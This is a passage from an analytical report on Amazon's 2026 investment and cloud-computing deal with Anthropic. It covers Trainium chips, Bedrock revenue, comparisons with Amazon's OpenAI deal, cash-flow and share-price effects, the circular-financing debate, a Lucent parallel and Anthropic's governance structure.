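Claude does not appear to be available in the Sovereign Cloud. Bedrock is available there, but AWS's regional lists for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 do not include the Sovereign Cloud. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that the models AWS announced for it were Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. AWS can install all of these without another company having to trust it with a secret model. For now, a German bank that wants Claude on AWS has to use the ordinary European regions or an AI Factory, which AWS also operates.

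US law can also interrupt the service without anyone requesting data. Export controls took Fable 5 offline in June for about three weeks, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). European customers whose requests were processed in Stockholm lost access too. Moving Claude to the Sovereign Cloud might not prevent another shutdown, since the US government could still direct Anthropic to withdraw a model.

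## Why Amazon made the deal and how investors reacted

Andy Jassy presented the deal mainly as an endorsement of Amazon's chips. In the announcement, he said Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Trainium "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon" (GeekWire). He explained Amazon's AI strategy more fully in his annual letter to shareholders earlier that month.

### A tenant for the data centers

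AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them, Jassy wrote in the letter, which Amazon excerpted on its website. The chips then last five or six years and the buildings more than 30. A customer who promises to pay for ten years removes much of the risk that a new building will stand half empty.

Jassy justified Amazon's plan to invest about $200 billion in 2026 by telling shareholders that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was building that year. He cited OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion and other agreements that were completed but unannounced, or "deep in process". These probably included Anthropic's.

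Anthropic's commitment is more valuable to Amazon as insurance against weak demand in the 2030s, when the capacity shortage may be over, than as a source of demand in 2026. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 and was selling capacity as fast as it could install it. Two large customers had asked to buy all of its Graviton capacity for 2026.

Anthropic's guaranteed $110 billion also covers only part of the cost of building all 5 gigawatts, which would be roughly $190 billion based on Epoch AI's estimate. The guarantee is ample for the first gigawatt, but before building the rest, Amazon would need firmer orders or would have to trust that demand will last.

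### A customer that proves the chips

Kachwala noted in April that Amazon was looking for customers for its AI chips. Any buyer has to adapt its software to Trainium, so it helps Amazon to show that a leading AI developer has already done so. With its second-quarter results, Amazon cited the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, "the two leading AI labs in the world", as evidence of Trainium's momentum.

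Amazon also saves money when customers choose Trainium over Nvidia's chips. Jassy expects Trainium, at scale, to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to AWS's operating margin on inference. These savings depend on volume, much of which comes from Anthropic. Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early February (Amazon, 2026), and in April Anthropic was using more than a million. Anthropic therefore accounted for most of the demand behind Jassy's statement that Trainium2 had "largely sold out".

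The run-rate revenue of the chip business has grown quickly, although Amazon changed what it counts.

| Announced in 2026 | Run rate | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| April | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, AWS's networking chips |
| July | Over $25 billion | "Chips business", presumably the same three |

Part of the apparent doubling between February and April came from adding Nitro. Jassy also told shareholders that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business stood alone. A chip company records the full price when it sells a chip, while AWS earns rent on the chip over several years. The $50 billion figure is therefore a reasonable comparison with Nvidia's sales, but Amazon does not collect that amount from outside customers.

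鲍 reported that by October, customers' commitments to Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts must make up a large part of the total, so this growth is weaker evidence of wide demand than it seems. OpenAI signed up two months before the April deal, so Anthropic's new commitment cannot have persuaded it, although Anthropic's earlier work on Trainium may have.

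### A model that sells

Amazon's own Nova AI models had generated little excitement by April, according to Kachwala. With Claude, AWS could sell a model its customers already wanted.

*Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside estimate of what this is worth. It puts Bedrock's first-quarter run rate at $5.5 billion and estimates that 80–90% or more of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. Bedrock accounted for only 4% of AWS's revenue but 30% of the increase in AWS's gross profit over the year.

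In their account, AWS earns two fees when it sells Claude on Bedrock, one for the infrastructure that runs the model and the other a share of the sale. They estimated that this left AWS an operating margin of about 55%, above AWS's overall 39.4% in the second quarter, according to Peers, in *Amazon’s Cloud Surge Wins Over Wall Street*. The risk is also higher, because a Bedrock customer can stop using Claude at any time, while a company renting chips under a long contract has to keep paying.

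These figures come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors, and Amazon has not confirmed them. They fit Amazon's own numbers reasonably well. Jassy said AWS's AI run rate was over $15 billion in the first quarter, and the SemiAnalysis estimate for Bedrock would be a little over a third of that.

The rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic is another attraction, but it explains little about the April deal. Most of the gain came from older shares and notes, which Amazon would have kept without the deal.

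### The agreement with OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, less than two months before the Anthropic deal, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The terms of the two deals differ in important ways, although GeekWire described Amazon as running "the same playbook" with both companies.

| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid at once | $15 billion | $5 billion |
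| Possible later money | $35 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Main condition for the later money | OpenAI meets milestones or goes public | Amazon delivers computing capacity and Anthropic asks for the money |
| New cloud spending | $100 billion, on top of an earlier $38 billion agreement | More than $100 billion, later specified as at least $110 billion |
| Length | 8 years | 10 years |
| Capacity | About 2 gigawatts | Up to 5 gigawatts |
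| Chips | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later generations, and Graviton |
| First new capacity | 2027 | Second quarter of 2026 |

The 2027 start for OpenAI comes from the first-quarter highlights that Amazon (2026) published in April.

Amazon offered OpenAI twice as much investment as it offered Anthropic for a similar amount of cloud spending. In return, OpenAI guaranteed more spending per gigawatt of capacity. Its $100 billion commitment works out to about $6.3 billion a year per gigawatt, or more if the capacity arrives gradually, compared with Anthropic's minimum of $2.2 billion. The OpenAI contract may also cover other services, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Amazon is much better protected if OpenAI's demand falls short than if Anthropic's does.

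Amazon also paid more for its share of OpenAI. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* (2026), the funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the $110 billion of new investment. At that price, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 6% of the company. Amazon holds more than twice that percentage of Anthropic for $18 billion because it started investing when Anthropic was small.

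The OpenAI agreement also gives AWS more to sell. AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. The two companies also agreed to build a service on Bedrock that lets OpenAI's models keep track of long-running work, and to develop customized models for Amazon's consumer products.

### Why Amazon backs two rivals

Jassy expects most customers to use several AI models, often within the same application. On the October earnings call, he said "there is not one tool to rule the world" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He predicted that within two or three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of the work customers need done. Some would be better at coding or visual tasks, and others would be faster or cheaper.

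If Jassy is right, the company that sells the widest choice of models benefits when any of them succeeds. He said Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power. By October, Bedrock offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business, and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Amazon.

Investing in both leading labs also protects Amazon if one falls behind. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, Jassy said in an interview, which Amazon published in part, that OpenAI was likely to be "one of the very big winners" and predicted a good return. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had already backed both companies, investing more than $13 billion in OpenAI and agreeing to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

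This protects Amazon against choosing the wrong lab but not against a fall in overall demand for AI. If demand fell, both stakes would lose value and both customers would need less computing power.

Nova still has a purpose in this strategy, even if few customers choose it over Claude. Amazon does not have to share the revenue from its own models or get anyone's permission to install them somewhere new. Amazon also lets companies train customized versions of Nova on their own data. Owning a usable model presumably helps Amazon in negotiations, because Anthropic and OpenAI know it has an alternative. Axios saw a long-term problem for the AI labs, which depend on competitors for computing power.

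### What the strategy costs

Amazon spent about $128 billion on capital projects in 2025. In February 2026 it announced a plan to spend $200 billion, which it raised to $220 billion in July, as D'Innocenzio reported. Most of the total goes to AI data centers, but it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 鲍, and Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

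The effect is clearest in free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. The spending column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Property and equipment, net ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

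Amazon's operations brought in 21% more cash in the latest period than in 2025, but its spending on property and equipment rose by 64%. Amazon also invested at least $10 billion in Anthropic and $15 billion in OpenAI in 2026, but free cash flow excludes these investments because they are purchases of shares.

Anthropic accounts for a limited part of Amazon's construction. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, the nearly 1 gigawatt that Anthropic expected by December would cost about $38 billion, equal to 17% of Amazon's planned spending for the year. Amazon must have spent some of that money before 2026.

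Jassy defends negative free cash flow as normal for a cloud company that is growing very quickly. For example, suppose a data center costs $10 billion and lasts six years after it opens. A company builds one in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and each starts bringing in cash the year after it is built.

| Year | Free cash flow if each data center brings in $3 billion a year | Free cash flow if each brings in $1 billion a year |
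|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 2 | −$17 billion | −$19 billion |
| 3 | −$31 billion | −$37 billion |

At $3 billion a year, each data center eventually returns $18 billion on a cost of $10 billion. At $1 billion a year, it returns only $6 billion. The company's cash flow looks much the same in both cases for the first three years, so Amazon's negative cash flow isn't evidence for or against Jassy's view. Investors have to judge by how quickly AWS grows and how profitable it is.

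### The share price

Amazon's shares closed at $250.56 on Friday, April 17, within 1.4% of their record close. On Monday, April 20, they fell 1.4% to $247.18 during the day, as tension between the United States and Iran weighed on the wider market. After the companies announced the deal that evening, the shares rose around 2.7%, Kachwala reported. That would put them at about $254, 1.3% above Friday's close.

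Amazon has roughly 10.9 billion shares, so a 2.7% rise added about $73 billion to its market value. This is far more than the guaranteed contract alone would justify. If AWS earned its usual operating margin of about 39% on Anthropic's $110 billion, it would make $43 billion before tax over ten years. Investors may have expected Anthropic to spend much more than the minimum, or welcomed the chance to buy more of a fast-growing company at a good price.

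Investors may also have been reacting to something else. Few people trade after hours, so small orders can move prices a long way. The 2.7% is also not adjusted for the wider market, which news about Iran could have moved that evening. A better measure would subtract the market's movement over the same hours. Even then, a single move of that size would prove little about a ten-year contract, since Amazon's shares had fallen by half as much that day without any news of the deal.

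Investors reacted more strongly to Amazon's $200 billion spending plan in February than to the Anthropic deal. The plan set off a fall that wiped out more than $450 billion of market value, according to Modern Retail (2026), about six times the gain on the evening of the deal.

Amazon's shares also fell on October 29, closing down 4.25% at $243.79 before the company reported its results, according to 凤凰网's *AWS云收入增长39% 亚马逊第三季度净利润下降2%、股价跌超5%* (2026). Alphabet's shares had dropped that day after a report of high spending and slower growth. Bishop (2026) reports in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* that Amazon's shares then fell by more than 7% after hours. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, also points to weak advertising growth and a disappointing profit forecast for the holiday season.

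Amazon's shares reached $287.20 after the deal, but by the close on October 29 they had fallen slightly below their price on the day of the deal. They fell back despite six months of faster cloud growth and a huge paper gain on Anthropic.

### What analysts expected

Analysts mostly welcomed the deal. Justin Patterson of the investment bank KeyBanc had raised his target for Amazon's share price from $285 to $325 the weekend before, partly because of Anthropic's growth. But he raised his forecasts for Amazon's revenue by only 1% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Even with Anthropic growing rapidly, its contribution is small relative to Amazon's total sales, which were $717 billion in 2025. Citi forecast that AWS would grow 37% in 2027, according to AllMind's *What Wall Street is saying about Amazon's deepening ties with Anthropic*.

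The doubts were mainly about cash. Creative Strategies' *The AWS Acceleration Thesis* was optimistic about AWS but reported that the prospect of negative free cash flow through 2026 and 2027 had made even friendly analysts cautious. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) questioned how well Amazon's profits reflected its business, warning that second-quarter earnings had beaten forecasts by an unusual margin because of non-operating income, primarily from Anthropic.

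### AWS since the deal

AWS's revenue growth rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 28%, 37% and 39.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. The third-quarter rate was its fastest in nearly five years. Its operating income also rose, from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later.

The April deal explains only part of AWS's growth, which had been speeding up since 2025, before the new contract began in May. Other clouds also grew quickly in the second quarter. Microsoft's Azure grew 43% and Google Cloud 82%, according to Tunguz. Both companies sell Claude and rent computing power to Anthropic, but they also have many other AI customers.

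Amazon does not report how much of AWS's revenue comes from Anthropic. Outside estimates of Anthropic's contribution to AWS's growth have risen steeply. In September 2025, Barclays estimated that Anthropic was adding about 1 percentage point to that growth and could soon add 4, according to Longport. In May 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Bedrock, mostly through Claude, to add 9 points to that growth in the second quarter.

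Amazon's figures for that quarter put AWS's whole AI business at a run rate of more than $25 billion, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. Even if all of that revenue had been new that year, it would have added only about 20 of the 37 percentage points of growth. Anthropic's purchases of AI services must have added less, since AWS has other AI customers and already had AI revenue a year earlier.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate for the third quarter. KeyBanc assumed in April that AWS received about 60% of Anthropic's cloud spending, according to Winsome Marketing's *Amazon's Q1 Earnings Could Get a Major Lift From Anthropic* (2026). KeyBanc made that assumption before the SpaceX deal, so the estimate applies the 60% only to computing under longer contracts.

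| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total computing costs | 9.9 |
| Part under longer contracts | 4.9 |
| AWS's 60% of that part | 2.9 |
| AWS's fees for selling Claude, at 60% of all cloud companies' fees | 0.7 |
| AWS's estimated revenue from Anthropic | 3.6 |
| Increase in AWS's total revenue over the year | 13.0 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic provided about 8% of AWS's revenue. It was already a large customer a year earlier. If it had paid AWS $1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, it would account for 20% of the growth. If it had paid nothing, its share would be 28%, or 11 of the 39.3 points. The estimate would be higher if Amazon also supplied some of Anthropic's short-term capacity, and lower if Google has taken a larger part of the longer contracts.

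Most of AWS's growth therefore seems to have come from other customers. Some of them may have moved to AWS to use Claude and then also paid for storage and databases, and estimates based on Anthropic's bills leave out that spending. But AWS was short of capacity throughout the period, so without Anthropic, Amazon could probably have rented many of the same chips to other customers and still had part of the growth that came from Anthropic.

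## Whether the money goes in a circle

Anthropic provided perhaps 8% of AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and critics say some of that money came from Amazon itself. They call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays AWS, AWS reports the payment as revenue, and investors value both companies more highly.

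The economist Dean Baker made this case on November 20, the day after Anthropic's listing. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, Baker (2026) argues that Amazon's money helped Anthropic pay for computing, both directly and because the backing of such a large company made other investors more willing to invest. Amazon then booked the rising value of its Anthropic stake as profit. Baker objects that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable", though he sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that is also a customer.

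Two of his figures need correcting, though neither correction weakens his argument much. He counts $5 billion of new Amazon investment in 2026, but EconoTimes found $10 billion in Amazon's 10-Q. He also attributes roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months to Anthropic, but the after-tax share was closer to 44%.

Critics of circular financing often treat four claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the revenue is fake, that demand is overstated, that the valuations support each other, and that one company's failure would hurt the other. AWS's revenue could be entirely real even if investors were overpaying for both companies. Amazon could also lose heavily from Anthropic's failure even if Anthropic had paid every AWS bill with its customers' money.

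### Following $5 billion

Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of new Anthropic stock and Anthropic spends all the money on AWS. The table assumes that AWS earns its third-quarter operating margin of about 39%, and that each dollar of computing brings Anthropic $1.70 in revenue, as it did that quarter. It leaves out tax, Anthropic's other costs and AWS's fees for selling Claude.

| Step | Amazon | Anthropic |
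|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the stock | Cash falls by $5 billion and investments rise by $5 billion; no revenue or profit | Cash rises by $5 billion; no revenue or profit |
| Anthropic spends the money on AWS | Revenue rises by $5 billion and operating profit by about $2 billion; cash rises by $5 billion, less running costs | Cash and profit fall by $5 billion |
| Customers pay for Claude | No change | Cash, revenue and profit rise by $8.5 billion |
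| A new funding round values the stock at 2.37 times what Amazon paid | Investments and non-operating profit rise by about $6.8 billion; no cash | No change |

After the second step, Amazon has in effect swapped computing for stock. It has most of its cash back, has reported $5 billion of revenue, and still owns the stock. But providing the computing cost it about $3 billion in electricity, staff time, and wear on its chips and buildings. If the stock became worthless, Amazon would write off $5 billion, and its $2 billion profit would turn into a $3 billion loss.

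The third step determines whether the arrangement can last. Anthropic could pay its next bill itself with $8.5 billion from customers, but without customers it would need another $5 billion from an investor.

The payments for Claude that Amazon collects and passes on to Anthropic are not part of the circle, because that money comes from customers.

The older convertible notes could create a more literal circle. Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion on them, without interest, when it filed its S-1. Zinner reports that when the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to be repaid by owing Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. Amazon could then keep money it would otherwise have paid Anthropic, perhaps including customers' payments for Claude. Amazon is unlikely to choose this while the notes are worth far more as shares.

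### How much of the AWS bill Amazon has covered

The $25 billion in Amazon's April offer equals about 23% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic committed to spend on AWS. The share falls if Anthropic spends more than the minimum, which it would almost certainly have to do to use the full 5 gigawatts. But the share is much higher over the first few months, because Amazon invested $10 billion within weeks while Anthropic's payments are spread over ten years.

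| Amazon's money | Anthropic's spending on AWS | Amazon's money as a share of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion, the whole April offer | $110 billion, the ten-year minimum | 23% |
| $10 billion, paid since April | $110 billion, the ten-year minimum | 9% |
| $25 billion, the whole April offer | $390–580 billion, if capacity rises to 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 at Amodei's prices | 4–6% |
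| $10 billion, paid since April | $6–7 billion, an estimate for May to November 2026 | About 150% |

Neither company has disclosed what Anthropic paid AWS in those seven months, so the last row is an estimate. At Sean's average of $11 billion a year, the minimum comes to $6.4 billion for the period. The $2.9 billion a quarter estimated from KeyBanc's 60% assumption gives $6.8 billion. The actual payments could be several billion dollars higher if AWS also supplied some of Anthropic's short-term capacity.

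Amazon has probably paid Anthropic more since April than Anthropic has paid for AWS computing under the new contract. At about $1 billion a month, Anthropic's payments would overtake Amazon's $10 billion in early 2027. If Anthropic also drew the remaining $15 billion and spent only the minimum on AWS, its payments would catch up in about August 2028.

Amazon's money could have covered the whole AWS bill so far, as Baker says, but that does not show Anthropic needed it to pay the bill. On September 30, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, 13 times what Amazon had put in since April. Nobody can say which dollars went to AWS, so a better test is whether Anthropic could have paid its bills without Amazon's investment.

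Anthropic's operating results suggest that it could pay AWS mostly with money from customers rather than investors. According to Rijo, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and $567 million in the third quarter. Its revenue over those nine months was $33.2 billion, so customers covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research on future models. It may still need investors to help pay much larger bills later.

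### Whether the revenue and the demand are real

AWS's revenue from Anthropic would be fake if AWS had supplied nothing, or if Amazon had overpaid for the stock so that Anthropic could overpay for computing. AWS has supplied computing, since Anthropic was using more than a million of its chips in April. Amazon doesn't appear to have overpaid for the stock, since in May other investors paid more than twice what Amazon paid in April. If it had overpaid, US accounting rules would generally require it to subtract the excess from its revenue.

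Mowshowitz's defense of Anthropic's finances also answers part of Baker's argument. He points out that Anthropic had spent "very little money", so most of the investors' cash had not gone to AWS or anyone else. This is good evidence about past spending, but Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more money than it has.

Baker's case is stronger when it includes Anthropic's other suppliers. Nolan reports that Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April and that Microsoft and Nvidia together committed up to $15 billion in late 2025. With Amazon's $18 billion, the total is as much as $43 billion, or about 30% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised, not counting Google's earlier investments. Much of the rest came from venture capital firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which do not sell Anthropic computing power.

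Outsiders can trace this wider circle only in part. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties with suppliers, investors and data center hosts. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases, including Amazon's, so Amazon's part of the circle is better documented than most.

It is harder to settle whether demand is overstated, as the title of Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble* (2026) suggests. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Amazon could not have created that many customers by buying stock in Anthropic.

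However, some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its customers. Zinner notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use or for their products, but the S-1 terms he describes do not include how much they spend. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙. Even if both were suppliers, other customers would have provided about three-quarters of its revenue.

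Genuine demand can also be temporary. A company that tries Claude for a year and then gives up has paid real money, but that year's spending is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast. Axios described corporate doubts about AI costs, and those doubts are a reason to question how long demand will last, whether or not Amazon owns part of Anthropic.

The claim is stronger for the AWS backlog than for revenue already earned. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at their full value, including amounts that buyers may never use. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic come to $248 billion, equal to 43% of its $578 billion backlog, but their true share is somewhat lower because AWS has already earned part of that money.

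These contracts depend on the labs' own growth forecasts. When Anthropic expects to sell more of Claude, it orders computing from AWS. AWS adds the order to its backlog and buys chips, and the makers of memory and power equipment get more orders. All of these companies can then cite strong demand, but much of it comes from a single forecast at Anthropic, so an error in that forecast would make the orders wrong too.

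### Whether the valuations support each other

A contract for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity makes Anthropic's growth plans more believable, which helps Anthropic sell stock at a higher price. The higher price raises the value of Amazon's stake, and accounting rules count that gain as part of Amazon's profit. If investors read that profit as a sign of how well Amazon's own business is doing, Amazon's shares rise too.

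Amazon did not control the price in the first part of this chain. It bought $5 billion of the $65 billion in Anthropic's May round, less than 8%, and daily trading on the Nasdaq has set the price since November 19. But the price investors pay for a small part of a company also sets the value of the rest. The May round covered less than 7% of Anthropic, yet it led Amazon to add $50.5 billion to its profit, as AllMind reported from the 10-Q. Only later sales by Amazon would show whether buyers would pay such a price for its whole stake.

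The last part has little support, since by late October Amazon's shares had lost all their gains since the deal. But anyone who relies on Amazon's reported profit could be misled. Baker calculates that Amazon's shares cost 21 times its reported earnings but nearly 40 times its earnings from operations. The shares look cheap on the first measure for a company whose cloud business is growing by 39% a year, but they look expensive on the second.

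### Lucent's loans to its customers

Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent young telecom companies money to buy that equipment. By late 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 28% of its annual sales of roughly $29 billion (excluding a chip business it later spun off).

One borrower was Winstar, an unprofitable phone and internet company. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and many similar companies failed around the same time. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years. The loss of orders did more damage, as Lucent's sales fell to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

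Like Lucent, Amazon is backing fast-growing customers that have promised to buy a great deal from it. The remaining $15 billion for Anthropic also depends on milestones for computing capacity, so Anthropic can get more financing as it buys more. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the size of those milestones in the contracts it published.

The sums are also comparable to Lucent's as a share of sales. Amazon has paid or offered Anthropic $33 billion, or 18% of AWS's annual run rate. The $50 billion for OpenAI brings the total to $83 billion, or 45%, well above Lucent's 28%. But unlike Lucent, Amazon has a large retail business that could absorb losses, and $83 billion is only about 12% of the whole company's 2025 sales.

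The main difference is that Lucent made loans, while Amazon mostly holds stock. Winstar had to repay Lucent on schedule whether or not its own customers appeared. Anthropic never has to repay stock, so Amazon's investment cannot push it into bankruptcy in the same way. But if Anthropic failed for other reasons, stock would protect Amazon less than a loan, because lenders are repaid before shareholders. Amazon accepts that risk in return for a share of any rise in Anthropic's value, which a loan would not provide.

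Lucent could also report a sale when it delivered equipment, even if it had lent the customer the money. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need, which raised Lucent's reported sales. AWS earns revenue as it supplies computing over ten years, so if Anthropic went bankrupt in 2030, AWS would lose future revenue but have few past sales to reverse. AWS also had little reason to push unwanted capacity on Anthropic in 2026, when Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage.

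Lucent could recover little from a bankrupt customer once it had delivered its equipment, especially since other failed companies were selling similar equipment. Amazon, by contrast, owns its data centers and can rent them to someone else. In October, customers were still taking capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it, and Amazon announced new AWS agreements with Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and others.

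Broadcom's $42 billion loan for chip rent looks much more like Lucent's financing, because Broadcom is lending a customer the money to pay for Broadcom's own product. According to Rijo, Anthropic can never receive the loan as cash, and the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% during a breach of the agreement.

### If demand for Claude fell

Demand could fall because customers use Claude less or because a competitor forces Anthropic to cut its prices. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic warned of price cuts in its S-1 and expects its growth to slow in any case. The table shows estimates of what Amazon would lose in three situations. They are based on the estimated $3.6 billion that AWS earned from Anthropic in the third quarter and on Amazon's stake, worth about $289 billion at the offer price of $83, including the unconverted notes.

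| What happens to Anthropic | AWS revenue | AWS backlog | Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its revenue stops growing | Little immediate change, but less growth than Amazon expects | No change | Probably falls, because the share price assumes growth |
| Its revenue falls by half, and so does its share price | Falls by about $0.5 billion a quarter, or 1% | No change while Anthropic can pay | Falls by about $144 billion |
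| It goes bankrupt and stops paying | Falls by about $3.6 billion a quarter, or 8%, until AWS finds new tenants | Falls by about $105 billion, or 18% | Loses nearly all of its value |

In the second situation, AWS would lose very little because Anthropic would still owe the minimum. If the minimum applies evenly, Anthropic's computing payments would drop from about $2.9 billion a quarter to $2.75 billion, and AWS would also lose half of its fees for selling Claude. Anthropic would probably cancel its flexible contracts with SpaceX first. Amazon's larger loss would be the additional spending, above the minimum, that it had expected when it planned the full 5 gigawatts.

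Amazon's profit would fall far more than its cloud revenue. If Anthropic's share price fell from $83 to $41.50, the shares Amazon already owns would lose about $80 billion in value, nearly three times its third-quarter operating profit, and that loss would directly reduce its pre-tax profit. The notes would lose another $64 billion, but that loss would not count toward profit. Amazon would not have to pay any cash, and its stake would still be worth about eight times the $18 billion it had invested.

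If Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon would lose nearly all of the $289 billion, which equals about 11% of Amazon's market value on October 29. It might recover some of the roughly $5 billion that Anthropic would still owe on the notes. Amazon would very likely survive, because its businesses other than AWS made an operating profit of more than $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic is therefore the more dependent of the two, since it would struggle to replace AWS, its primary cloud provider.

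How quickly AWS could replace Anthropic as a customer would depend on why Anthropic failed. If customers had moved to a better model from OpenAI, AWS could sell them that model through Bedrock and rent OpenAI the chips. Some capacity would sit idle while the new customer adapted its software to Trainium. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium outside AWS, which would give it another outlet for new chips.

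If companies cut their spending on AI in general, OpenAI would need less computing too. Amazon could then lose money on its stock in both labs while up to 43% of its backlog was in doubt, and other cloud companies would also be looking for customers. Lucent's customers failed together in much the same way. Amazon might eventually find another use for the buildings, but the chips last only five or six years, and it would have paid for them long before it knew whether anyone else wanted them.

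## Amazon's influence over Anthropic and the competition authorities

Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic's issued shares but has almost no formal say in the company's decisions. Most of its influence comes from its other roles, especially supplying computing power that Anthropic would struggle to replace.

### Who has the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows the description in Anthropic's S-1.

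| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Full |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up, with a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
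| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to elect the other three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In late October, one seat was empty and none of the six directors was an Amazon executive. They were the two Amodeis, a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, the head of the drug company Novartis, and a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

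The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. In October, the trustees were a global health expert, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist.

When the trust fills the "designated" seat among its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and let employees decide. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If employees kept the trust's choice out of that seat, the trust would have only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic may have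 changed that rule when it went public.

Amazon does not take part in any of these votes. Even if each of its shares carried a vote, it would have only about 7% of the total, because the founders would still have 50.1%. The legal exception for Class N is narrow. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular, so Amazon could use that vote to protect its own shares but not to direct the company.

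### What Amazon can ask for

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership in 2024. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon's rights also included consulting with and advising Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and raising concerns about those issues with the company. The CMA removed other details from the published text at the companies' request.

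Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found similar rights when they studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes at least one partnership in which the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one, the developer effectively had to keep the models it offered on its partner's cloud as current as those it sold directly. The staff did not name the companies in either case.

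A right to be heard is much weaker than a veto, and neither document describes an Amazon veto over Anthropic's decisions, although the missing passages could contain one. It is also unclear whether Amazon still has its 2024 rights. Anthropic's agreement with its investors was not public before the listing, as loops notes, and such agreements often end investors' rights to private information when a company goes public.

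### Leverage without votes

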